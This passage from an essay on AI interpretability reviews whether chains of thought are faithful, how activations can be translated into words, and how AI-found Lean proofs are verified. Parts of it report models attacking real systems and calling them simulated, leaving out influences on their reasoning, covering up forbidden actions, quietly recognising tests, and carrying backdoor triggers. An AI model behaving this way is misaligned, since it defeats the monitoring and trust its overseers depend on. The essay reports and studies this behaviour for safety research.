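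Some of the other synonyms may be left over from the start of training. For four of the seven new words, the researchers started with the numbers for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word that made it overuse "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which are unrelated to "like" and had almost no effect.

A new word is not always better than plain English. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained one new word to make the language model Mistral 7B give short replies and another to make it give replies that a child could follow. The first word worked about as well as an ordinary instruction to be brief. The second moved the model 69 per cent of the way to the target, while an ordinary instruction moved it 86 per cent. This isn't surprising, since both concepts already have good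 descriptions in English. When the researchers asked the model about the second word, it sometimes replied with made-up words such as "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word itself.

### Whether control is understanding

Anyone can now use "lack" to get shorter replies from Gemma, but few people would say that they understand how Gemma interprets the word. They know only one of its effects. They might guess that "a lack poem" or "a lack apology" would be short, but they would have little idea how else it would differ from an ordinary one.

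In an even clearer case from the follow-up study, the researchers trained a new word to stand for replies to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than its usual reply to the same question. They could measure this property exactly, but they did not explain in ordinary terms what such replies have in common. Gemma produced replies of this kind 67 per cent of the time when they used the new word, compared with 28 per cent when they gave it five examples instead. They could therefore name the property and exert considerable control over it without understanding it well.

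Replacing a word with Gemma's description of it tests whether the description works on a model, so it doesn't test human understanding either. "Lack" partly passes that test even though it baffles people. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They think a new word makes the concept easier to learn, which is plausible, though people would still have to learn it. People who share a word can collect examples, argue about borderline cases and notice when two of them are using it differently. A new word can also stop researchers from assuming too soon that a model's idea of "good" is the same as theirs.

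### Learning by conversation

The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't ask it why their own moves were worse, whereas a language model can answer questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models should teach people about the models themselves as a good tutor would, by tracking what the learner knows and offering help before she asks. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. Its pupil understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it sets her puzzles just beyond her ability, answers her questions, and slowly introduces a concept they call "super_chess_37".

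They also propose a test of whether the learner has understood. For an input *x* and the model's output *y*, a machine concept has some true value

*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*),

such as whether the model would consider *y* a good reply to *x*. The learner sees new cases and predicts *c* for each. Suppose a model approves of half of a set of 100 new replies. Someone who guesses will be right about 50 times. If a learner was right 55 times before the lessons and 85 times after them, she has learned something about the model's taste. If nobody can find out the true value, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether she gets better at some task, such as winning chess games.

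Someone who learns a concept from a machine might have learned just as much by studying examples alone, so a fair test needs to compare the two. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses a standard under which a system is an "ultra-strong" learner only if what it teaches people improves their performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data themselves. A program passed such a test in 2018. People could not reliably work out a certain concept from examples, but they could apply the program's definition of it to new cases.

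Language models have not always taught so well. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which people practised on electrical circuits. The practice was meant to teach them a general strategy of choosing the most informative test. To find a single break in a string of lights, for example, it is best to test the middle first. Some people studied alone, some read explanations that a language model had helped to produce, and others read short explanations by experts. The researchers then tested everyone on two other kinds of problem with a similar structure. They concluded that the model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy, though current models may do better.

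Anyone taught this way has to trust the model, which might deliberately mislead her. It might also mislead her unintentionally. Kim and colleagues note that models have little information about why they do well or badly, much as native speakers can rarely state the rules of their own grammar. They concede that examining the model directly may be better for high-stakes questions, such as whether it is deceptive.

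The prediction test addresses part of this worry. If a model's explanation is that it gives flowery replies higher grades, a learner can check this by predicting its grades for a hundred new replies. Someone other than the model should choose those replies, because the model could pick ones that fit its explanation. The test also can't reveal much about situations it leaves out. A model could be perfectly predictable during the test and still behave differently when it has real power.

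A learner can also make perfect predictions and be wrong about how the machine works, like someone who thinks the clock arithmetic network subtracts 113 from large totals. But she would do badly at predicting what happens when researchers remove one of the network's dials, because her theory has no dials. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar way to question a model that might be lying. Researchers would alter its activations while talking to it, as surgeons sometimes talk to patients during brain operations, and ask it to explain the effects. The model would not have chosen the changes, and the researchers could see for themselves what each one did.

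## How much of a model's thinking can be read

To find out how a model reached an answer, researchers can ask it to explain itself, read the chain of thought it wrote along the way, or try to translate its activations into words.

### Why models write down their reasoning

A language model produces each word in one pass through its layers, from first to last. A result from the last layers can get back to the first ones only as text the model has written. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do 20 in a single pass. It then needs ten passes, and after each of the first nine it has to write down whatever it will need for the next.

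In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading chains of thought largely because hard enough problems force a model to put part of its working into text, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. On easier problems a model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to, so the text may have little to do with how it got the answer.

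The argument gives good reason to expect the chain of thought to contain some of the reasoning behind the answer to a hard question. It doesn't guarantee that all of the reasoning is there, or that people can read it.

### Causes that the text leaves out

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a chain of thought mentions something that affected the answer. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

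A reader of one of these chains would find a sensible argument for A and no mention of the professor. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment never mentioned the position of the stockings.

Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The network uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the total is near 92, while the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

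The model learned to add because adding helped it predict text, and it learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written. Training never required the two to match, so the model probably wasn't lying. It also gave its explanation after doing the sum, whereas a chain of thought is more like thinking aloud during a task. Ericsson and Simon considered thinking aloud much more trustworthy in people than explaining afterwards. The experiment with hints shows that a chain of thought can still leave out a great deal.

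A chain of thought can also contain statements that had no effect on what the model did. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real systems it was attacking were simulated. It may have attacked them because it believed this. Or it might have attacked them anyway, and written this as an excuse or because similar sentences were common in its training. The text would look the same in each case, so Anthropic's September 2026 analysis has good reason to warn against inferring the model's beliefs from its chain of thought. Telling the cases apart requires changing the evidence about whether the systems are real, as Anthropic did, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

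The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had the same difficulty with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute found that Astra often considers in its chain of thought whether its surroundings are simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affects Astra's behavior.

### Text that people can't make sense of

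Training usually rewards a reasoning model for reaching the right answer, whatever its chain of thought looks like, so little keeps the chain in good English. Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found that many, though not the Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could understand, and then gave a readable answer. The chains were less readable on harder questions.

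When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the strange passages are not just noise. They are probably not an efficient private code either, because when a model tried the same question repeatedly, the attempts that contained more of them didn't succeed more often. Perhaps some of the passages help for a reason unrelated to their content, for instance because every extra word gives the model another pass through its layers.

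Astra's chains are much more readable than that. The UK institute found that Astra writes in a compressed style, more so than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its testers could generally follow the reasoning, but they found more phrases with no clear meaning than in Sol's. They expected some of these phrases, though not all, to make sense to someone who knew the context, such as the levels OpenAI uses to classify cybersecurity requests. They also saw early signs that the reasoning becomes harder to read later in a long task.

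Shorthand is a fairly mild obstacle because people can learn it, as nurses learn to read a doctor's notes. The phrases that would remain unclear even in context are more worrying, but nobody has shown that they express concepts people couldn't learn.

### Work done without text

A model can also do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a language model with 3.5 billion weights that can run its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each word. As they allowed more repetitions, its scores on reasoning tests rose, until it was doing about as much computation per word as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. All of the extra computation took place in the activations, where the researchers did find some structure. When the model handled certain numbers, its activations moved in loops from one repetition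 to the next, which the researchers compared to the circular patterns in networks that do clock arithmetic.

Models without such loops are also getting better at this. The UK institute gave models competition maths problems and had them answer immediately, with no chain of thought. Astra could solve half of the problems that take about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that the figure for Astra may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in its training data. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

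These results are consistent with Korbak and colleagues' argument, but they reduce the number of problems it covers. A model that can do 100 steps in one pass instead of 20 can solve a 200-step problem after writing down a single intermediate result.

### Why OpenAI relies less on chains of thought

Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries not to judge the chain of thought during training. If training rewards only the result, it doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks good, so the text is more likely to be an accurate record. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from long-term pressure to look good. That reason is sound, but protecting the chain of thought can't make a model write down reasoning that it doesn't need to write down.

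Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on models' written reasoning. First, models now reason while they use tools and exchange messages with people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate what it supervises from what it leaves alone. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they have become much more capable without written reasoning.

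OpenAI's tests of Astra support the second reason. Researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of roughly 1,000 words or pieces of words, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The less a model can control its chain of thought, the safer it is to assume that the text is its actual reasoning.

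To measure how informative the chains are, OpenAI has a second model read them and answer a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score depends on how often the reader is right when the answer is yes and how often it is right when the answer is no. One such measure multiplies the two rates:

score = (share of real cases it finds) × (share of other cases it clears).

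A reader that always answers yes finds every real case but rules out none of the others, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A reader that finds 90 per cent of the real cases and rules out 80 per cent of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

By OpenAI's measure, readers learned less from Astra's chains of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes shorter chains and more often writes none or almost none. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains. In one test, researchers added a patient's own opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. However, Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

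Astra still seems to need text for hard problems. When OpenAI gave it maths problems that it needs at least 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve, a reader with the full record of its work could always tell that it was working on them, as Korbak and colleagues would predict.

### Turning activations into words

If less of the reasoning is in the text, researchers have to look for it in the activations. For several years their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands or millions of patterns. It rewrites each long list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, say 2 times pattern 17 plus 0.7 times pattern 4,052, and is trained to make the sum as close to the original as possible. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and try to identify what they have in common. Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden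 Gate Bridge this way. But the dictionary can have unexpected gaps, and it can be hard to work out what a pattern means.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second copy receives only these paragraphs and is trained to reconstruct the activations from them. Training rewards the first copy for paragraphs that lead to accurate reconstructions.

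This procedure doesn't require the paragraphs to be readable, and in some early experiments they turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers largely prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another model, and by penalizing the first copy for straying too far from its starting point.

In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The paragraphs for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had started the next one. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the rhyme with a mouse or a house. So the paragraphs had captured something the model was using, although the edit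 didn't always give a clean result.

The method can also show that an answer came from an unexpected source. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the method's paragraphs, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method based on sparse autoencoders gave the same result.

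### A number for what the words leave out

Because the second copy sees nothing but the paragraphs, the error in its reconstruction indicates how much the words have left out. Pierucci and colleagues describe the quality of the reconstruction as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues calculate it as

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

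Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 4) at some point in a text and (0, 0) on average. If the second copy rebuilds them as (3, 2), the squared error is 0² + 2² = 4, and the original activations' squared distance from the average is 3² + 4² = 25. The score for this one case would be 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

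The first training, on summaries, gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description of fewer than 500 words or word pieces therefore preserves more than half of the variation in typical activations from one layer.

This comes closer than anything else so far to measuring what a description of a model leaves out. The missing 20 to 40 per cent is what this pair of networks failed to express within a length limit, so it doesn't show that the same share of what goes on in these models can't be put into words. The scores were still rising slowly as training continued, and a longer description might also have raised them. As with Chaitin's theorem, failing to find a good description proves very little about whether one exists.

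The score also weights variation by its size, regardless of its importance. For example, one activation might track the topic of a conversation and typically vary by 10 either way, while another tracks whether the model suspects it is being tested and varies by only 1. The squares are 100 and 1, so a description that covered only the topic would still score 100/101, or about 0.99, even though a regulator would probably care more about the suspicion.

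The second copy is also a network, so it might be picking up information from the wording that no person would notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. Still, the second copy started out as the same model, with the same representation of Korean history. From the words "Korean history", it can fill in a long list of numbers that a person couldn't. A high score therefore shows that the words are enough to identify the activations, but not that a person could use them to understand what the model does with those activations.

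The paragraphs also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, they mentioned a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Claims about themes were accurate more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several neighbouring points in the text. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

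Statements about what the model suspects are harder to check than statements about the text, which researchers can compare with the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests as tests. They sampled 50 points from each response and counted the response if the paragraphs for any of those points showed such awareness. On this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, 4 per cent of responses showed awareness. The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they strengthened a pattern associated with being tested. These results are good evidence that the paragraphs reveal something the model hasn't written. But the measure doesn't show how strongly the model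 suspected a test, and an awareness rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect paragraph would describe only one layer at one point in a text. If each paragraph took about 375 words, explaining a 1,000-word conversation would take roughly half a million words, or 33 hours of reading, and the reader would still have to work out how one set of activations led to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses. Its descriptions of Nanda's clock arithmetic network might have mentioned angles, but someone would still have had to find the trigonometry the network used.

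### The part a model is ready to talk about

A second method looks for the activations that a model could readily put into words itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change. They make a tiny change to the activations in one layer and calculate how it would affect the last layer, both for the next word and for later ones. They repeat this for a thousand different texts and take the average:

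*J* = average of ∂(last layer) / ∂(chosen layer).

For each word in the model's vocabulary, *J* gives the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word at some point. Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern might lead to "seven" in one text by accident, but if it does so across a thousand texts, it probably has something to do with seven.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's output.

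About 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at a time. The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from such a small set. The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer, yet the model's reports depend heavily on it. In one experiment, the model thought of something from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers tried to change its choice, for example from soccer to rugby, by swapping parts of the two representations.

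| What they swapped | How often the new item entered the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The word patterns themselves | 88 per cent |
| The part of each representation inside the J-space | 59 per cent |
| The part outside the J-space | 5 per cent |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 or 7 per cent of each representation's variation, and the researchers had adjusted all the swaps to the same strength. Like the example of the suspected test, this real case shows that a small part of the activations can matter far more than its size suggests.

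The other 90 per cent of the activations may still be easy for people to describe, even if the model isn't ready to put them into words. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage about past events. When the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. The model used tense in both cases, and tense is easy for people to describe.

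Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models secretly trained to misbehave when they see a certain trigger. Such a model may be unable to state the trigger even though researchers can detect it by examining the network. A method that relies on the model to put things into words might miss the trigger.

A more basic limitation is that the lens detects only patterns tied to single items in the model's vocabulary, mostly words and pieces of words that people already use. A concept without a name could at best appear as an odd combination of familiar words. The method is therefore good at finding human concepts that the model uses without stating them, but poorly suited to finding the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe. It also gives noisy results in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported a version that was better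 at detecting intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they presented it as preliminary, and it still translates activations into a list of words.

### Giving up on the complete account, for now

These tools reflect a change in interpretability researchers' goals. In December 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe.

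A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking their mechanisms into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts work together. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. This is partly because models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators urgently need to know what they were "thinking". But a complete description of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce. The experience of people who spent years trying is better evidence for the third premise of the description argument than any count of possible distinctions, although it shows only that such a description is hard to find.

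Translating activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for monitoring models in use. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

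## Mathematical proofs that are checked before they are understood

Anthropic's tools can't yet establish that a description of a model's thinking is accurate, but in mathematics people can verify a model's conclusion without such a description if they have a proof and a way to check each step. The child in Edward's chess example could check all 125 lines of a forced mate this way and still not see why it worked. In November 2026 mathematicians were in the same position with the most famous open problem in their subject.

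### How a small program checks a huge proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians, and uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics.

Suppose the library contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even, and someone has also proved that 12 is a multiple of 4. To show that 12 is even, she applies the first result to the second. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, confirms that the first result applies to anything of the form "*n* is a multiple of 4" and that the second has this form, with *n* = 12. If she supplied a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3 instead, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof consists of many such steps,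 and checking them requires no insight into the proof's overall direction.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether finding the steps took genius or a million bad guesses by a computer. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust whoever or whatever found the proof. A longer proof takes longer to check but doesn't need a more complicated kernel. The programmer Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement of a theorem is right, in theory only the existence of its proof matters.

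The formal statement still has to be right. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends checking whether the formal statement in an AI-written proof means the same as the theorem in English, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

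Kernel bugs are also a danger. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. He published two reports on such flaws in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision, and also proved that this kernel's method can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. A translation of the kernel into another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs it.

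### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) are spread out. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. In one equivalent form, the hypothesis is that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the estimate is wrong by less than

√*x* × ln *x* / (8π).

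There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is too high by 38,263, well within the error of about 1.1 million that the hypothesis allows. Computers can confirm many such cases, but showing that the hypothesis holds for every *x* requires a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The note didn't contain the proof. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, and that posting an enormous document nobody could read would be inappropriate.

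The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Experts had earlier vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people had run the code, and several kernels had accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

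So within about a day mathematicians had better grounds for accepting this proof than they have for many journal papers, although nobody could explain it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who said that Alpöge's own outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

A proof that people can read can be much less secure than one checked by computer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a broader version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Computer checking can also help an author understand his own argument. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had solved a well-known problem about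 magic squares. When he rewrote his proof in Lean, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and then saw that he had never proved it.

### The search for a readable account

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. After a very early look, he thought it used the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of ideas connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. In Torres's summary, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

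Rubinstein had a 164-page guide ready on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both written with the help of AI models. The longer version derives the hypothesis from an upper limit on a sum over powers of primes. It reduces the proof of that limit to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which compares three versions of the Lean code, lists an exposition by another author, Zhuk, that had reached edition 9.0 by 23 November.

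On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Fukui counts 112,827 lines in its compact edition, about 76,000 of them code. At five seconds a line, without sleep, reading the original would take nearly three years and reading the compact edition about six and a half days. All the kernels had accepted the new proof by 26 November. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge himself had said he bet most of the original was unnecessary.

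On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared the next day, builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein to give a short derivation, but Holtz says it leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. AI agents have also explained the compact version piece by piece, but no human had refereed their explanation when Fukui described it in November. As of early December, people can read about large parts of the strategy, but there seems to be no complete account that mathematicians have read and vouched for.

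Even a complete account will need checking against the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's written proof of a different result, in fluid dynamics, did not correspond to the Lean proof released for it. A reader could therefore follow every step of the written proof without following the one that Lean had checked. Similarly, Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 described a method it hadn't used.

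It's too early to say whether the proof contains any really new concepts, because nobody has fully absorbed it. Zador, who isn't a mathematician and says so, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof required a new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess positions. If that assessment holds up, the proof is hard to follow mainly because it is long and draws on many fields, and people can divide the work of understanding it among themselves.

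The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. According to Fukui, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of more than thirteen million lines. Experts have understood a human proof of that theorem since the 1990s.

### Results that people absorbed within weeks

Other AI proofs from the same autumn have been easier to understand. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows a larger error in the estimate of the primes. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through it. Alexander Dunn, one of the experts, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of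 the techniques it used, so the people best placed to explain the proof already knew much of what was in it.

Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Imagine a host with a list of conditions like "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", each with three options, who wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 guests. Cleverer methods can rule out many lists at once, but according to the hypothesis, the time that the hardest cases take must still grow at least as fast as

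2^(δ × *n*)

for some fixed number δ greater than zero. The new algorithm beats this for every such δ, because its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. If the exponent were √*n*, for example, going from 100 guests to 400 would raise it only from 10 to 20.

OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm by 16 October without human input.

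The third result concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An engineer who knows the cost of each possible cable between a hundred villages could use one to connect them all for the least money. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that always finds a minimum spanning tree in time proportional to the number of possible links, without using random choices. The problem had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

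Several things probably made these results easier to understand. An algorithm is a procedure, so a researcher can try it on a puzzle with six guests or a network of five villages and watch what happens. The spanning tree problem also had a long history of near misses. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to solve it in linear time using random choices, so a specialist could look immediately for what replaced the randomness. And the spanning tree paper came with much of the explanation already worked out, whereas Alpöge released code that he couldn't yet explain himself. But the comparison is rough, because the Riemann proof had been public for only two weeks in early December. Explaining it may also have seemed less urgent, since it was already certain to be correct.

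### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their strategy is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, you could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for it, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs five.

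Some maps have no country like that, so Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one. A computer then showed that none of the arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. No human could do all of this by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof meant admitting an element of experiment into mathematics.

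Fukui reports that four mathematicians published a simpler computer proof in 1997, and that in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed one that a general proof checker, similar to Lean, could verify from start to finish. Nobody now doubts that the theorem is true. But half a century after Appel and Haken, there is still no proof short enough for people to check without a computer. The cause is only the number of cases, each of which a patient person could understand.

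### What mathematicians want from a proof

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof. He thought it showed that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was. Thurston saw human understanding as the thing mathematicians produce, a view he had formed partly because of his own early success. After he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, other mathematicians began to leave the field. Some had heard that he was cleaning it out. He concluded that people had wanted ways of thinking from him more than finished results.

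André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in another setting. *Bernhard Riemann* (2026) recounts an interview from Weil's old age in which he said he had once hoped to prove the hypothesis itself, and later hoped to read and understand a proof.

Until recently, a proof that had been checked was usually also understood, because whoever wrote it had to understand most of it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for human understanding, and have become a worse one now that machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He proposes giving people academic credit for a compelling explanation of a theorem, as they used to get for proving it.

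*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) divides mathematical activity more finely, into knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out. Knowledge consists of the results available to mathematicians and the arguments and evidence for them. Understanding means that a person grasps how the ideas depend on one another clearly enough to question them. After the certification on 21 November, mathematicians had the knowledge, since they could say publicly why they accepted the Riemann hypothesis, but they could not yet say which ideas in the proof mattered or where else those ideas might lead.

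Making sense of a body of results means fitting it into the rest of mathematics, which may have to change to accommodate it. When mathematicians discovered geometries in which parallel lines behave differently than in Euclid's, they eventually had to revise what they meant by geometry. Making sense of a result can lag behind understanding it, as with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had simpler proofs of the refutation within days, but many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, and somebody has to work out which of them still hold.

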